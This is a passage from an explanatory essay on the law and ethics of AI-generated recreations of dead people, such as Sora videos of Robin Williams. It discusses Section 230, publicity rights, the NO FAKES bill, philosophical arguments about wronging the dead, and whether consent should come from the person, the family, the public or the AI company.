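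OpenAI's position is weaker. Section 230 shields a service from liability only for information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the material. The fan typed a description, while OpenAI's model generated the face, the voice and perhaps the words. OpenAI could argue that the fan chose the subject and the model only followed instructions, but that argument is hard to make when the model created the video. The question remains open, and New York's statute expressly leaves Section 230 unchanged.

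### The First Amendment defence

The First Amendment limits governments, not companies. As Munshi notes in *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), OpenAI was probably free to block any content it chose. But a fan or a company could use the amendment to resist a California statute, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that falsity alone does not remove the amendment's protection.

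In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a publicity claim against a free-speech defence, siding with Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, after a television station broadcast his whole act. The court compared the right of publicity to patents and copyright, which let people profit from their work, and said it had "little to do with protecting feelings or reputation". That reasoning fits poorly with the Williams family's complaint, which is mostly about feelings and reputation.

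California's test comes from a 2001 case about an artist who sold T-shirts and prints with his drawing of the Three Stooges. The state's Supreme Court asked whether the work was "transformative", meaning it added enough new expression to be more than a celebrity's likeness. The artist lost because his drawing was a skilful but conventional portrait.

A realistic replica of Williams does badly on that test because it is meant to look and sound like him. The fan could argue that the scene and dialogue are new, and that the court was worried about people taking a celebrity's economic value, while a free clip takes very little of that value. I expect an elaborate satire to win and a bare imitation to be a close case, but the courts have not settled how the test applies to AI replicas.

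### The NO FAKES bill

A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would replace some of this patchwork with a national right over digital replicas of the living and the dead. Under the version in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), the right would last ten years after death. The holder could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years, by showing recent authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness.

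That condition could have counted against Williams, because his own deed forbids new commercial uses. A Senate committee added a clause that counts a film or recording still on sale as use, which Williams's films should satisfy. If someone died at least ten years before the bill becomes law, as Williams did, the holder of the right would have to register within 90 days of the law taking effect. Malcolm X's heirs might also gain a right that New York does not give them, if recordings of him are still on sale.

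The bill would cover free clips as well as commercial ones, with exceptions similar to California's for news, satire, parody and biography. A company would be liable for supplying a tool only if the tool's main purpose or only significant commercial use was replicating particular people without authorisation, or if it was marketed for that use. The developer of a general-purpose video generator would not be liable merely because people could use it to create replicas. Platforms that host users' videos would have to remove a replica after a valid notice, along with later uploads of the same file. A family's representatives could get a clip removed from Sora's feed, but the bill would not oblige OpenAI to stop the model from making another.

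Members of Congress introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026, the bill's fourth introduction in about three years according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. On 30 September its Republican sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee, but Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that he thought it could threaten satire and other protected speech.

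The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a related objection in *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), which called the bill "another layer of internet censorship". The exception for satire partly addresses this worry, but a platform that receives a complaint may find it safer to remove a joke than to defend it. Despite Cruz's objection, the Senate could still pass the bill by an ordinary vote. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

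## Who should decide whether a dead person is recreated?

The law usually gives this decision to whoever holds the rights, which in Robin Williams's case means a foundation or a trustee. Whether they should have it is a moral question, and there are serious arguments for giving it instead to the dead person, the family, the public or the AI company.

### The dead person

Spitale and Germani argue in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) that an acceptable recreation requires the dead person's own intent, recorded while they were alive. Permission for one use does not imply permission for another. They note that someone might be happy for relatives to read their diary, but not for an AI to use it to write new statements in their name.

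This view assumes that someone who no longer exists can be wronged. In 1984, the philosopher George Pitcher asked, "How is it possible for so much dust to be wronged?" (quoted by Franchitti in *I Owe It to Her*). His answer, as Hauskeller (2017) explains in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, is that the victim is the person who was once alive. For Pitcher, an event harms people when it goes against their important desires or interests, whether or not they know about it. A father whose son dies abroad has suffered a misfortune even if the news never reaches him. People also have desires about what happens after their deaths. If someone later frustrates such a desire, the harm falls on the living person who had it, because it was true all along that the desire would fail. On Pitcher's account, a studio that sold a Robin Williams hologram in 2030 would harm the man who signed the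 deed forbidding it.

The studio would not be changing the past, by the reasoning in *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025). In the paper's example, a smoker announces her last cigarette and then lights another five years later. The new cigarette makes it false that the earlier one was her last, but it doesn't cause anything to happen five years before.

Hauskeller objects that if it is already true that a desire will fail, then the future is already fixed. He adds that no life would ever be finished. A writer whose masterpiece burned after his death would have had a bad life until someone found a copy 200 years later and his life became a good one. Ernest Partridge, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected more bluntly that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life."

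Yet both men accept that people can wrong the dead. Hauskeller compares harming someone to kicking them, which you can do only if they are there, and wronging someone to vilifying them, which you can do in their absence. Breaking a promise to a dead man wrongs him even if it cannot make his life worse. This gives his wishes some authority over a video, though a few philosophers, such as James Stacey Taylor, deny that the dead can even be wronged.

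A harder problem is whether a desire still counts once the person no longer has it. Heathwood discusses Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to at 50, nobody owes him the ride, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to the dead, who no longer want anything. Those who think the dead can be harmed reply that some desires, such as a wish for cremation, do not depend on our continuing to have them. Heathwood points out that even if the boy insisted at six that he wanted the ride whether or not he later changed his mind, it would still seem silly to hold him to it. But a will or a deed differs from a child's whim, because an adult makes it for a time when they will be unable to want anything.

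The public seems to give great weight to the dead person's wishes. *Resurrection Consent* (De Gruyter, 2024) describes a survey of 222 American adults that the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki ran in August 2023. Participants read about Catherine, an invented woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash, and whose friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android". When nobody knew what Catherine would have wanted, 11% found this socially acceptable. Iwasaki then told about half of them, chosen at random, that she had agreed to it in life. Of this group, 58% found the plan acceptable and a quarter found it unacceptable. Iwasaki told the others that she had objected, and 3% of them found it acceptable. The study had no control group, and people might answer differently about a ten-second clip of a film star.

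Most people leave no instructions, and someone who died in 1965 or 2014 could hardly have left any about Sora. Their silence is not consent, but we can't infer much from it about what they would have refused. We can more safely infer a general wish not to be demeaned. In *Speaking of the Dead*, Geoffrey Scarre argues that posthumous slander can set back an interest in reputation that the person had while alive, and that very few people are wholly indifferent to how others will remember them. This is a strong argument against the crude Malcolm X videos, but a much weaker one against a friendly clip of Robin Williams on a park bench.

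### The family

When the dead person left no instructions, the family is the obvious substitute. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, whose work Spitale and Germani discuss, would ideally require the person's own consent, and at least the permission of the next of kin. Relatives often knew the person best, and a recreation is most likely to hurt them. "If suddenly you started receiving videos of a deceased family member, this is traumatizing," said Constance de Saint Laurent, a professor at Ireland's Maynooth University, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle*.

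In March 2024 a synthetic video showed the dead Chinese singer Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father asked for its removal, saying that nobody had consulted the family. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reports that China's Civil Code lets close relatives protect certain interests of the dead, and that on 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI uses that infringe those interests.

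Scarre accepts that it is cruel to distress a widow by maligning her husband, but he distinguishes this wrong to her from a wrong to him. A grieving family therefore has a strong reason to be heard about recreations it has to see. But the family may not know what the dead person would have wanted, and its members may disagree. Heirs may also sell what the dead person would have refused to sell, which is presumably one reason Robin Williams did not leave the choice to his heirs.

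Iwasaki's respondents gave parents only limited authority. When he added that Catherine's parents had agreed, acceptance of the recreation rose from 11% to 27%, but 57% still found it unacceptable.

Families can also make a dead person appear to say things they never said. In 2025 the relatives of Christopher Pelkey, who died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona, made an AI video of him for his killer's sentencing. Spitale and Germani report that the avatar spoke forgivingly to the gunman, that the family wanted Pelkey to speak "for himself", and that the judge said he "loved that AI". Pelkey never wrote a statement about his own killing, though he may well have been a forgiving man. Zelda Williams's complaint about "puppeteering" applies to this video too, even though the people who chose Pelkey's words loved him.

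A family veto would be most dangerous when the dead person deserves criticism. Scarre explains that Kant rejected the rule that one should speak only good of the dead, and held that a well-founded accusation is still acceptable. If relatives controlled every depiction, Saddam Hussein's family could block a reconstruction of his crimes as well as the silly clip of him in a wrestling ring.

### The public

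Kant also thought that anyone may defend a dead person's reputation, by "the right of humanity as such". If strangers may defend the dead without asking the family, they arguably shouldn't need permission to criticise them either. The law professor Marc Blitz makes the corresponding legal argument for deepfakes. According to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, he regards them as expression that the First Amendment presumptively protects, though he accepts that the government may regulate some of them.

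People already make up words and scenes for the dead, and a work's realism is a poor measure of how badly it treats its subject. Peter Shaffer's play *Amadeus* (1979), later a film, shows the composer Antonio Salieri as Mozart's jealous murderer, a portrayal Scarre calls "wholly fictional". Although it used only actors, *Amadeus* has probably damaged Salieri's reputation more than the park-bench clip could damage Williams's.

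Realism matters more to the audience. Someone watching an actor play Salieri knows that no camera recorded the real man, but a realistic fake can pass for a record of something that happened, as the maker of the supposed "private recording" of Williams evidently hoped. Such fakes can also do harm beyond the people they fool. De Saint Laurent's larger worry is "that people stop trusting what's real".

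A clear label removes much of this danger for viewers who see it. But as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *Beloved Afterlives*, it doesn't show whether anyone authorised the video, or whether the words come from the dead person or the model. It also doesn't answer the complaint about puppeteering. That complaint may be too broad, though, because it would also apply to Shaffer, who chose Salieri's lines just as a Sora user chooses Williams's. The remaining difference is that the deepfake uses the person's own face and voice, which someone could reasonably mind more than an actor's imitation. If someone has said they do mind, an invented chat on a bench seems a weak reason to override them, while satire and serious history are stronger ones.

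A rule that treated all recreations alike would also match public opinion poorly. In an online survey of 1,000 people in Japan in February 2025, 30–40% were receptive to AI images and videos of historical figures, people from the early twentieth century or their own ancestors. Fewer accepted interactive uses, such as chatting with the recreations.

### The AI company

Families and courts usually get involved only after a video exists, while the company that runs the model can stop it from being made. The company's default rule also applies to everyone who never contacts it. OpenAI's opt-out allowed depictions until someone with authority objected. This helped people making history and satire, because they did not need permission from heirs who might be hostile or impossible to find.

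Dead people who have nobody to object for them are left unprotected. The BBC's *OpenAI stops 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes* quotes Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI, who welcomed the decision but said that many dead people lack "well known and well resourced estates". He feared a "free-for-all" over everyone who was not very famous. The screenwriter Alex Hirsch, quoted by PC Gamer, accused OpenAI of letting users play with celebrities' corpses "until their families beg you to stop".

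Iwasaki compared the two defaults with a simple model. Let *b* be the benefit a person expects from their own recreation, which is negative if they dislike the idea, and let *e* be the effort of recording a wish. Under opt-out, people object only if *b* is below −*e*, so a company may recreate people who dislike the idea too mildly to bother objecting. Under opt-in, people consent only if *b* is above *e*, so those who mildly like the idea miss out. Iwasaki argues that opt-in is probably better if most people dislike the idea, because nobody is recreated against their interests and fewer people have to record a wish. In his survey, 59% said they would refuse if they were Catherine, and 28% said they would agree.

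The model also helps explain why opt-out favours the famous, since objecting is easier for an estate with lawyers than for an ordinary family. But the model includes only the interests of the dead person and their relatives. It leaves out historians, satirists and their audiences, who would bear much of the burden of opt-in.

Under a strict opt-in rule, for example, even Richard III's defenders could not make a realistic video of him, because nobody could consent for him. Scarre describes a society of more than 4,000 members who defend the king against his reputation as a murderer. An exemption for the long dead would allow them to make such a video, but Scarre argues that the passage of time does not in itself weaken a dead person's moral claims. He accepts that the standards can be somewhat looser for people who cared less about their reputations in the distant future, and he doubts that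 Richard cared what anyone would think of him today.

The best default is probably opt-in for realistic videos of people within living memory, with exceptions for satire, news and history. Companies would sometimes misapply those exceptions, since a filter cannot easily distinguish satire from cruelty in a one-line prompt. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, also noted that other companies may allow what one company forbids, Hürriyet Daily News reported. A voluntary default can therefore protect people only on the platforms that adopt it.

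Many companies leave the decision to whoever uploads the material. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 services, including memorial sites, chatbots of dead people and pets, and tools that copy voices or faces. Fifty-three relied only on the uploader's word that the represented person had agreed. Only 11 described a clear process for reporting impersonation or getting a recreation taken down. The researchers did not test the services, so some may have better controls than their pages show.

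### A recreation its subject agreed to

Michael Bommer gave about as full a consent to being recreated as anyone could. After he was diagnosed with terminal cancer, he worked with the company Eternos on a version of himself that his family could talk to. He recorded 300 phrases so that it could copy his voice, and he answered questions about his life and views. His family knew about it before he died.

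Bommer's consent still left much unsettled. The system can give new answers in his voice, and a listener may be unable to tell which answers come from his recordings. It depends on Eternos and on outside language models, which may change after his death. Bommer's wife was unsure whether she would use it. According to a German report cited in *Beloved Afterlives*, the system would belong to her and she could delete it. She needs that freedom because his consent could not oblige her to talk to it.

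Consent given once is even less adequate when a recreation keeps saying new things. Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese adviser on university admissions, died on 24 March 2026, and independent developers soon released unofficial AI versions of him. In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo analysed 115 posts about them on the social network Xiaohongshu. When a commenter doubted that one version could keep up with changing job prospects, its developer proposed collecting other people's views, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training the model on them. Zhang would then appear to recommend things he had never considered. Even if he had agreed to a recreation of his past advice, his consent would not obviously have covered presenting other people's views as his.

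*Beloved Afterlives*, by the same researchers, concludes that any decision should take into account whether consent was given at the start, but that this isn't enough to settle the question. It proposes that every recreation carry a record of who authorised it and on what basis, and that the provider distinguish recorded words from invented ones. Relatives and others with a plausible stake could demand a review, though none would have an automatic veto. The provider would have to preserve the disputed material, identify the authority for it and explain its decision. Nobody has yet tested whether this would work, and reviewing millions of short videos would be far harder than reviewing a few private memorials.

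Under such a scheme, Zelda Williams could have challenged the park-bench clip without owning her father's rights. OpenAI would have had to say who authorised it, and if it was an ordinary fan video, nobody had. She should then have won unless the maker could defend the clip as satire, commentary or history.
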